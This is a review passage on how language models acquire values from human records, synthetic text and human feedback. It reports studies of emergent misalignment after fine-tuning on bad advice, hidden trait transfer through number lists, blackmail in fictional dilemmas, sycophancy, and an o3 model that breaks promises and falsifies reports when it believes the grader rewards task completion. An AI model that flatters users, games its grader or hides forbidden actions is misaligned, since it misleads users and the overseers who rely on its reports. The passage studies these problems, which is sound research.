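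Pretraining may also have taught models some bad habits. Shaw and colleagues found that one small model's reasoning predicted what somebody in a bad mood would be *likely* to do, which is a sensible way to predict text but a poor way to decide how to behave. They suggest that examples of people behaving well in adverse conditions may be fairly rare in pretraining data. Later instruction tuning did not reliably correct the problem, and it made some, but not all, of their models more sensitive to irrelevant stories.

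Lazar attributes blind refusal to training after pretraining, and the large differences between companies' models make this plausible. Their verdicts on everyday conduct can differ just as sharply. In a study of more than 10,000 personal conflicts that people described on Reddit, Llama 2 labelled the writer at fault in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku labelled the writer not at fault in 86.9%. Companies' pretraining data also differ, but probably not enough to explain nearly opposite verdicts.

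Models were most coherent on questions about life and species and least coherent on religion and personal freedom, for reasons that are less clear. Lazar suspects that later training gives a model a consistent character only on subjects close to those it covered, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the mix of characters it learned in pretraining. Ajayi and colleagues suggest more simply that people disagree about religion and the models reproduce the disagreement. If so, a model trained on the writings of a society that agreed more might be more coherent without having better moral judgment.

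Present evidence suggests that models have learned a wide range of moral considerations from text and can apply them well to a situation that someone has already described. They are less reliable at weighing those considerations consistently, and there is little evidence that they act on them. None of these tests examined manner, which is probably the part of the doctor's skill that a family would remember longest.

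## Human records and synthetic text as training material for values

A developer who wants a model to have a good doctor's manner needs text that shows it. The developer could collect letters and conversations left by people who already have that manner, or describe it in writing and have a model generate thousands of examples. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, the field first relied on large human-curated datasets and now relies increasingly on synthetic data, partly because of cost. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that experts write good training examples but can't write enough, and that public human text may contain harmful material.

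### The argument for selecting records

The case for using human text instead goes like this:

1. Some moral skill is tacit.
2. Authors who write text to teach values can put into it only what they can articulate.
3. Records of practice carry at least some of the rest, because skill affects what people write whether or not they can describe it.
4. So developers should select good records rather than write value data.

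Some moral skill is tacit, but much of it is only relationally tacit, meaning that a patient interviewer or a model with enough transcripts can put it into words, as Cho and colleagues did with maths tutors. The argument that text can't transmit moral know-how depends on skill that stays tacit even after someone has tried to articulate it. Judging how seriously to take a parent who complains every term is more likely to be such a skill than the habit of saying "Good try".

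People can convey moral know-how in examples that they could not state as principles. Suppose a kind nurse tries to list her rules for comforting a frightened patient and manages five. If she instead writes an imaginary conversation with such a patient, she has to decide what the nurse in it says first, which question she lets pass and when she stops talking. She will decide most of this by what sounds right, as novelists often do, and the conversation will show a good deal that the five rules leave out. But the imaginary patient can say only what the nurse thinks of, while a real one might have surprised her.

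Human records contain skill that nobody has described, but only where it affected the words, and many of the best records are private or were never made. For some situations no human record can exist. For example, nobody can have recorded how a decent person treats copies of himself, because no person has had copies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention working comfortably with many copies of oneself as a trait that an AI system may need and that rarely appears in fiction, along with being comfortable with having no lasting memory.

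Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Selection is attractive because people can recognise a good letter they could never have specified, but they can also do this with generated letters. A hospital could have a model write a thousand conversations and ask experienced nurses to discard the ones that seem unconvincing. The argument also wrongly assumes that a model writing to a specification can add nothing beyond it.

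### What a model adds when it writes the examples

A model that generates letters of condolence has already trained on many written by people. If it has learned to put sympathy before practical matters, its letters will do so even when the specification doesn't mention the order, and another model can learn the order from those letters. Synthetic text therefore passes on patterns from human writing that no one has stated, including bad habits.

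A model that generates training text can't pass on a custom it failed to learn. This matters most for methods such as the one in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025), in which a model trains on prompts and preferences it generated itself. Such training may help the model apply what it has learned more reliably, but it adds no new evidence about how people behave.

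Rare cases are the easiest to lose. Suppose a model trains on 100 human letters, one of which is to a man whose estranged father has died and tactfully avoids assuming that he is heartbroken. The model learns the proportions exactly and writes 100 new letters by drawing at random. The chance that none of them deals with such a case is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A second model trained only on the new letters would then have nothing to learn it from, and neither would any later model. If each model trains only on the previous one's letters, the chance that the case has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

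Researchers call the damage from repeated rounds of this kind *model collapse*. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024, found that models lose rare material first and that their output eventually barely resembles the original text. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that collapse depends on discarding the human data. When they added each round of synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. In the example, this would mean keeping the letter about the estranged father in the training data.

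Even a single round can lose some rare cases, and handling rare cases is a large part of tact. This loss is a greater danger than full collapse, because developers seldom put value data through five rounds. They therefore have good reason to keep human records in the mixture, even if most of the training text is synthetic.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

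1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes says it is the cat, and may add "Purrfect!"

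Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in models whose weights are public. The original experiments had fine-tuned such models by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves a model's original matrix of weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are much smaller matrices that the training adjusts, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. Models acquired the preference at middling ranks, acquired it more weakly when the rank was very low or very high, and didn't acquire it when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers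 when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. OpenAI's models acquired preferences more reliably, but the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to say whether the same explanation applies.

The numbers probably contain no hidden message about animals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another, which would be odd if the student were picking up a faint meaning in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier findings that the teacher and student need to share a base model and that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Zhao and Zhong (2026),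 in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

Subliminal learning is therefore not a good model of how kindness passes from a letter to its reader, because a person could study the numbers for years without learning to like wolves. The experiments do show that a developer who reads every line of a synthetic dataset may still miss something that affects the student model.

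Human records are not automatically safe from this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher writes nothing. Researchers score existing examples by how well they agree with a teacher that has been told to favour some trait, then train the student on the high-scoring examples. If a developer uses a model to choose the best ten thousand letters out of a million, the selection may convey some of that model's preferences, even though people wrote every letter.

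### Bad advice about cars

Training text with an obvious meaning can have surprisingly broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This result is known as *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then showed that emergent misalignment doesn't require training on code. They had GPT-4o write questions about subjects such as health, law, careers and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, slightly more so with the subtly wrong ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested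 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo 3 7B, a smaller model. A judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned before fine-tuning, and far fewer after it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Questions about safety and harm produced the most bad answers, but everyday questions about other people produced some too.

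To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into millions of separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In documents of the kind used for pretraining, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The models seem to have learned from human writing what a certain type of person is like, and fine-tuning on bad advice made them act more like that type.

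*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already has. Erosion may contribute, but Wang and colleagues got much the same result from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had much less alignment to erode. The misalignment was also easy to undo, since it disappeared after the model trained on insecure code received 200 good examples.

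A model trained on moral examples may learn what sort of person would have written them, as well as what they are about. For example, a man who befriends widows for their money might write them kind, tactful letters. Each letter might pass inspection by someone collecting moral examples, but if the letters contain any sign of his motive, a model trained on them could learn to be manipulative in other situations too.

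Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on flawed human work: insecure functions from real software, wrong solutions to maths problems, and questions and answers that were broken or violated content rules. This is the closest this research comes to a direct comparison between human and synthetic data, and the results were quite different from those for synthetic data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when it had also become incoherent, and at points in training when it was still coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active, and good human data caused nearly as many problems as bad human data.

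The two sets of errors were made for different reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that human text is safer. People who write insecure code are usually careless or in a hurry, whereas GPT-4o gave wrong answers because researchers had told it to. A fairer test would use text that people wrote to do harm, such as emails from fraudsters, and Wang and colleagues don't rule out that this would cause emergent misalignment. Human text also made the model less coherent, even when the examples were good, probably because they were unlike anything it would have written. The problem shrank when GPT-4o reworded the examples very slightly.

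### Refusals, reasons and stories

The best-known text written to give a model values is Anthropic's constitution for Claude. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* traces its history. In 2022 Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a plain list of principles, then trained it on the results. The list published in 2023 drew on sources including the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss a 20,000-word version that describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The constitution is stated guidance, but models generate most of the material that teaches it to Claude.

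*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training text made this way. The researchers were trying to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as the blackmail test. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each kind of text, averaged over three dilemmas.

| Training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
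| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger quantity | 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises *a user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little. To get examples with more reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to take its uncertainty seriously, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in every example in both sets, but the examples with more reasoning helped more, roughly as Annas's view of skill predicts. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the reasons might not explain the whole difference.

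The advice is the most interesting material because the model wasn't practising the behaviour being tested. It learned to help a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking the rules, and then behaved better when it could break them itself. Models can give sound advice and still act badly, as E.V.R. did, but here training on advice improved conduct, at least in these dilemmas. The model also improved on a broader audit, where models trained on cases like those in the test did not do as well.

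The most important step in producing the advice was revision. After drafting each answer, Claude reread it alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that misbehaved 22% of the time, wrote most of the advice. It could evidently give better advice than it would have followed itself when it had the right passage to consult and a chance to revise.

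Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of the stories concerned blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In about 12,000 of them, the narrator described how the character set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. Authored text has an advantage over records here, because a story can include what somebody considered and rejected. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological details made the difference or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

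### Training a manner

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) worked on something closer to tone of voice than blackmail is. They gave small public models eleven different characters, including "loving", "sarcastic" and "remorseful". In their example responses to someone asking where to buy steroids, all the models shown declined to help, but a caring one gently suggested healthier approaches and a sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger.

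For each character, Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions while following these sentences, and a smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then generated 12,000 more texts for its own training. Of these, 10,000 were reflections on its character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 were conversations with a copy of itself. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, and the researchers say this variety made the final models write better and made model collapse less severe.

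This extra text made the characters more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". A program tried to identify the character from the second answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy rose from 0.79 without the self-generated text to 0.95 with it for one model, and from 0.66 to 0.86 for another. The ten sentences describing each character had covered only what it *should* be like, but the models drew on their existing ideas about people and also became less inclined to show opposing traits.

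The tests measured whether the loving model's style was recognisable, not whether the model was good at love. A model that comforts everyone in the same warm voice would do well on them, but a widow who wants to know how to register a death may find that voice exhausting. All three models were small, and other models did most of the judging.

### Where the training failed to carry over

OpenAI tried a method similar to Anthropic's use of stories on a model about the size of its o4-mini, with much less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of the model. The first trained on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose to behave well. The second trained on a similar set in which they choose to behave badly, and the third trained on neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code,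 without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, both sets of documents gave similar results, at least as good as with no documents, and on one benchmark the stories about bad AI systems worked better than those about good ones. When the models worked as agents, the versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that any documents on the subject may have made the model more alert to it, but has no firm explanation.

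The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Kutasov and colleagues' documents described Claude, and later chat training could connect that description to the assistant, whereas OpenAI's documents described many fictional systems. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think the connection to the assistant matters. They trained models on documents discussing the principles their developer wanted them to follow, and found that two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents had discussed.

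Anthropic doesn't assume it fully understands the effects of its own training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the company increasingly needs research on the inner workings of models to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The update also refers to incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. *Teaching Claude Why* gives an example of training that did not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on cases like those in the blackmail test and hardly ever failed it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models trained on different material.

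### Teaching a character or drawing one out

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all at Anthropic, think that fine-tuning mostly draws out a character that a model could already portray. To predict the next line of a novel or an argument on a forum, a model needs some understanding of the people involved. Pretraining therefore teaches it to portray many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this the *persona selection model*. On this view, the question to ask about each training example is what sort of character would say such a thing.

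Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this might work. Suppose a model starts out 95% confident that the Assistant is a careful adviser and 5% confident that it is a saboteur. A saboteur would give a certain piece of bad advice about brakes 90% of the time, and a careful adviser would make the same mistake 5% of the time. After one example, the probability of a saboteur is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

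After a second, independent example, the probability is about 0.94. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how training on bad advice about brakes could affect a model's answers about banks. If the user had *asked* for bad advice, both characters would give it and the probability would hardly change. This is consistent with experiments in which models trained on insecure code that the user explicitly requested did not become broadly misaligned. For the same reason, a cruel letter in a collection may do less harm if the surrounding text makes clear that it is there as a warning.

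Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this picture, in which fine-tuning only updates such probabilities, is too strong. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a *user's* message about a coin toss that would decide its next task. It wrote that the coin landed on the side that gave it the task it preferred 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. The model showed no such bias before fine-tuning, so preferences from fine-tuning had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Researchers also disagree about how much fine-tuning can add. In one study, small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles apparently from scratch.

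Training seems to draw out ordinary decency rather than teach it. That would explain why 200 examples can restore a model's good behaviour, and how Claude Sonnet 4 could write the advice that improved it. Teaching plays a larger part where no human example exists, and Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new type of character for later training to draw out. This may work only partly. Even after training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what *they* believe, which suggests they had learned about the character without fully identifying with it.

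If fine-tuning mostly draws out characters that a model learned in pretraining, then synthetic value data still depends on human records, because the model learned those characters from them. This supports part of the argument for curating human records, but it makes pretraining, rather than fine-tuning, the best place for them. If a developer removes every awkward, patient conversation between ordinary people from the pretraining text, no constitution may be able to draw out a character who knows how to have such a conversation.

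### What a fair comparison would need

No published experiment seems to compare the values or conduct of models trained on selected human records with those of models trained on synthetic text. *BridgeAlign* (2026) has a suitable design, but it tests writing in the humanities and social sciences rather than values or conduct. It compares human, mixed and synthetic datasets of 210,000 examples each, using the same training settings and human judges who don't know which model wrote each text.

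A comparison of value data could start with one pretrained model and give copies of it equal amounts of text on the same situations:

- letters and conversations from real life, which experienced nurses, teachers and the like have selected;
- scenes that the same sort of people have written for the purpose;
- text that a model has generated from a written description;
- generated text from which the same judges have selected the best.

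Wang and colleagues' results suggest rerunning the human versions with very light rewording by the model, so that unfamiliar style doesn't distort the comparison. Researchers would also need to check where the "human" text came from, since large training sets routinely mix human and model writing (*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, 2026). They should also use more than one generator, because the effect of document quality is "poorly understood", according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which compares documents that three different models wrote from the same template.

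The tests would have to include uncommon cases, such as the man with the estranged father, and long tasks in which moral questions come up without being pointed out. Bereaved people should judge the letters, since they know what it is like to receive one. The results for the selected synthetic text would probably be the most informative. If it did as well as the selected records, the judges' ability to recognize a good letter would matter more than who wrote it, and developers could use that ability without reading anyone's private letters.

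## What practice and correction add to text

A nurse who can recognise a good letter of condolence can pick out training examples, and she can also judge which of two replies to the same message is better. Developers can then train a model on her choice without asking her to explain it. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, lets a model practise and gives it some correction.

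### From choices to a score

Nurses can't read every reply that a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which replies they would choose. It gives each reply a score r. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which Kilov and colleagues used to compare models with the public. The probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference:

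P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a widow writes that she keeps laying the table for two. Reply A says that forty years of habit won't stop in a month, and reply B lists bereavement services. If 75 out of 100 nurses choose A, training pushes the scores apart until the formula gives A a 0.75 probability of being chosen, which happens when the difference is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. A high score may therefore mean only that a reply was better than some very bad ones.

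After many such choices, the reward model can score replies that no nurse has read. Developers then train the language model to write replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the result for a choice between two options. If the model was equally likely to write A or B to begin with, then afterwards

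P(model writes A) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(r_A − r_B))

where γ is larger the harder training pushes towards reward. If γ is 1, the model writes A 75% of the time, just as often as the nurses chose it. If γ is 3, it writes A about 96% of the time. A quarter of the nurses preferred B, perhaps because they had met widows who wanted practical help, but the model now hardly ever offers it.

### Judgement without reasons

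A nurse who can only say that a reply "felt off" can still reject it. If nurses reliably reject similar replies, the reward model can learn what they have in common, even if nobody can name it. Unlike the author of a manual, the nurses pass on their ability to recognise good conduct without having to describe it.

Learning through practice and correction resembles apprenticeship more than reading does. In Polanyi's account, an apprentice tries something, and the master nods or shakes his head. *Value Internalization* (2024) models how learners adopt the wishes of their caregivers, and notes that training on human ratings works in much the same way.

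But a choice between two replies conveys at most one bit of information. It doesn't show whether the nurse disliked the advice, the tone or the length. An apprentice can ask what was wrong, or see where the master is looking. A master can also pick up the chisel and do the job properly, whereas a nurse who thinks both replies are clumsy can only choose the less clumsy one. And a master roofer hears about it if the roof leaks, but the nurse never learns what the widow did.

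### Flattery in personal advice

People who ask for advice often like to hear that they were right. Researchers use *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

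The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet people in these experiments thought the flattering replies were better, trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the replies significantly changed people's judgements of the conflict.

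An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of the same study found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. That person isn't there to rate the reply. The experiments are limited because they measured what people intended to do about fairly minor conflicts, not what they did.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of about 38,000 actual conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. These rates are not comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, which came from cases where the writer was apparently at fault. A Claude model graded the conversations and may have been lenient.

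Flattering language doesn't always make advice harmful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which advice from a measurably sycophantic model, on average, made people's choices more alike and, where there was a correct answer, more accurate. The researchers allow that flattery may confirm people's existing views more when their identity is at stake. A quarrel with a sister is probably closer to that situation than to a question with a correct answer.

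Ratings can be misleading even when they come from the person affected. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases the conversations undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users at first rated them positively.

### How far raters are to blame

Perhaps models flatter people because raters reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three collections of human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often raters chose the reply that agreed more, minus how often they chose the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

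| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters did not strongly prefer flattery in general. In all three collections the two replies were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena users were the exception, as they clearly favoured replies that agreed with invalid moral claims. One possible reason is that they were judging answers to their own questions, and people are poor judges of advice about their own recent quarrels. But this is only a guess, because the collections also differ in their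 questions and in the models that answered them.

A weak preference can grow in training. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena users chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. If γ were 3 and the replies differed in no other way, a model trained on those choices would write the more agreeable reply about 75% of the time.

Replacing human raters with a model that follows written criteria doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with another model as its grader. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the grader's instructions emphasised a value such as empathy or social harmony than when they played it down. The researchers picked values likely to have this effect, so the result may not be typical. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that models trained on ratings that reward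 affirmation learn to confuse supporting a person with endorsing what the person believes. A kind friend can comfort someone without agreeing that her sister is a monster, but the instruction "be empathetic" doesn't explain how to do this.

Not all sycophancy comes from raters or graders. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models that had already been trained.

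### Learning to please the grader

One model may tell the truth because its developers want it to, and another because it wants a good score. As long as the grader rewards truth, both will give the same answers and get the same scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished such models by changing what a model believed about its grader.

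Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted.

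In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader wanted the task finished | Believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also taught models that graders preferred a different style of code from users or from company leaders. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was smaller and less certain on some tests.

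These results come mostly from programming, and from a run that lacked the training developers normally use to make a model behave well. They show that rewarding good behaviour can leave a model's honesty dependent on who it thinks is marking, but not that a model trained on nurses' choices would learn to care only about the nurses' approval. Some apprentices also tidy their benches only when the foreman is coming. A foreman who works beside them all year will probably notice, but a rater can't detect the same behaviour in a model by reading one reply.

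### Practice in simulated situations

Doctors can practise breaking bad news with actors before they face a real family. Developers have begun to give models something similar.

To make Claude less sycophantic, Anthropic looked at how people push back when they talk about relationships, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to write imaginary conversations. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic then tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the practice caused this, because much else had changed between the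 two models. The grader worked from a written document, so this method doesn't draw on the unspoken judgement of people who are good at giving advice.

Other researchers use games, in which an action at least has consequences. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes training on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Betrayal pays better whatever the other player does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Because the game repeats, a player who betrays a partner may suffer for it later. The model's reward was

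R = R_game + β · R_reasoning

where R_game is its winnings, β is a weight, and R_reasoning is a score from 0 to 4 that another model gave to its moral reasoning. The score depended partly on whether the reasoning supported the action. Nobody had checked this judge against human moral judgements, and a model could raise its score by learning to write the kind of reasoning the judge liked.

Adding rewards together also lets a large enough gain outweigh wrongdoing. If β is 1 and a betrayal wins five extra points, the model comes out one point ahead even if the betrayal cuts its reasoning score from 4 to 0. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of research on training ethical agents, notes that some methods don't guarantee that moral principles will hold when breaking them brings a much larger reward. It also notes that several don't make clear where their moral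 values come from.

A simulated person may also fail to object when a real one would. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) warns that scoring agents on whether they reach their private goals can overlook coercion, and that success in simulation does not ensure that agents are suitable for use with people. Actors who play relatives can at least tell a doctor that she made them feel hurried.

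### Speech, video and what happened afterwards

Recordings would restore some of what transcripts leave out, such as a shaking voice. A model trained to predict how a video continues would do better if it learned which tones of voice come before tears.

Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did for 45 years. They think it would still lack what Collins lacked, a general apprenticeship in physics before joining the specialists. In their view, a learner needs *structured* exposure, whereas models take in whatever is available. They also consider it dangerous to feed models unlimited speech, because nobody could control or correct so much new material afterwards. A hospital could apply the point about structure by recording consenting doctors and patients, then training a model on routine visits before the hardest conversations.

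Recordings usually stop when people leave the room, though. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts don't show how people acted on Claude's guidance, and suggests interviewing them later. Developers could go further and reward advice according to how things turned out, for example whether two sisters were speaking again after six months. But this would be slow, because researchers would have to follow about 1,600 families for each style of advice to have a good chance of detecting that one style reconciles 55% of families and another 50%. Somebody would also have to judge whether each outcome was good, because a quarrel can end when one sister gives in to a bully.

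### Correction and upbringing

Collins describes developers who correct a model after pretraining as surrogate parents, and thinks their correction comes too late. He accepts that people learn from correction all their lives, but says they "already have the basic building blocks of truth and consistency". Without these, in his view, a model has only a set of judgements that adults inserted afterwards. The late version of o3 fits his description quite well, since whether it kept a promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

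Brennan and colleagues take the opposite view and call learning from human rewards *socialisation*. In their mathematical model, an agent repeatedly has to choose between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and it keeps count of which choice people reward. If they have rewarded the task T times and the rule C times in a certain situation, the agent chooses the task with probability

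(T + 1) / (T + C + 2)

With enough experience, the model chooses each option about as often as people reward it. After 139 rewards for observing the rule and none for the task, it breaks the rule less than 1% of the time. If developers then train it for 21 rounds that reward only the task, the chance that it breaks the rule rises to about 14%. The effect of the earlier training mostly lasts, but the model has an even chance of breaking the rule at least once in the first 14 of those rounds.

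Small neural networks behaved similarly if they kept training on their whole history. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97% of the time after fewer than four task-only rounds per situation. Developers who correct a model and then train it on programming may therefore need to keep the earlier corrections in the training data, though nobody has yet shown that large language models follow the same pattern.

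This answers part of Collins's objection by showing how correction could produce a lasting disposition. But an agent that counts rewards has no concern for truth unless people reward it, and they can only reward what they can see. Pretraining may supply some of the foundation Collins thinks is missing, since a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model's behaviour. Brennan and colleagues point out that socialisation leads to whatever the environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to value. Children can also learn to flatter their parents, but parents live with the result and have years to notice.
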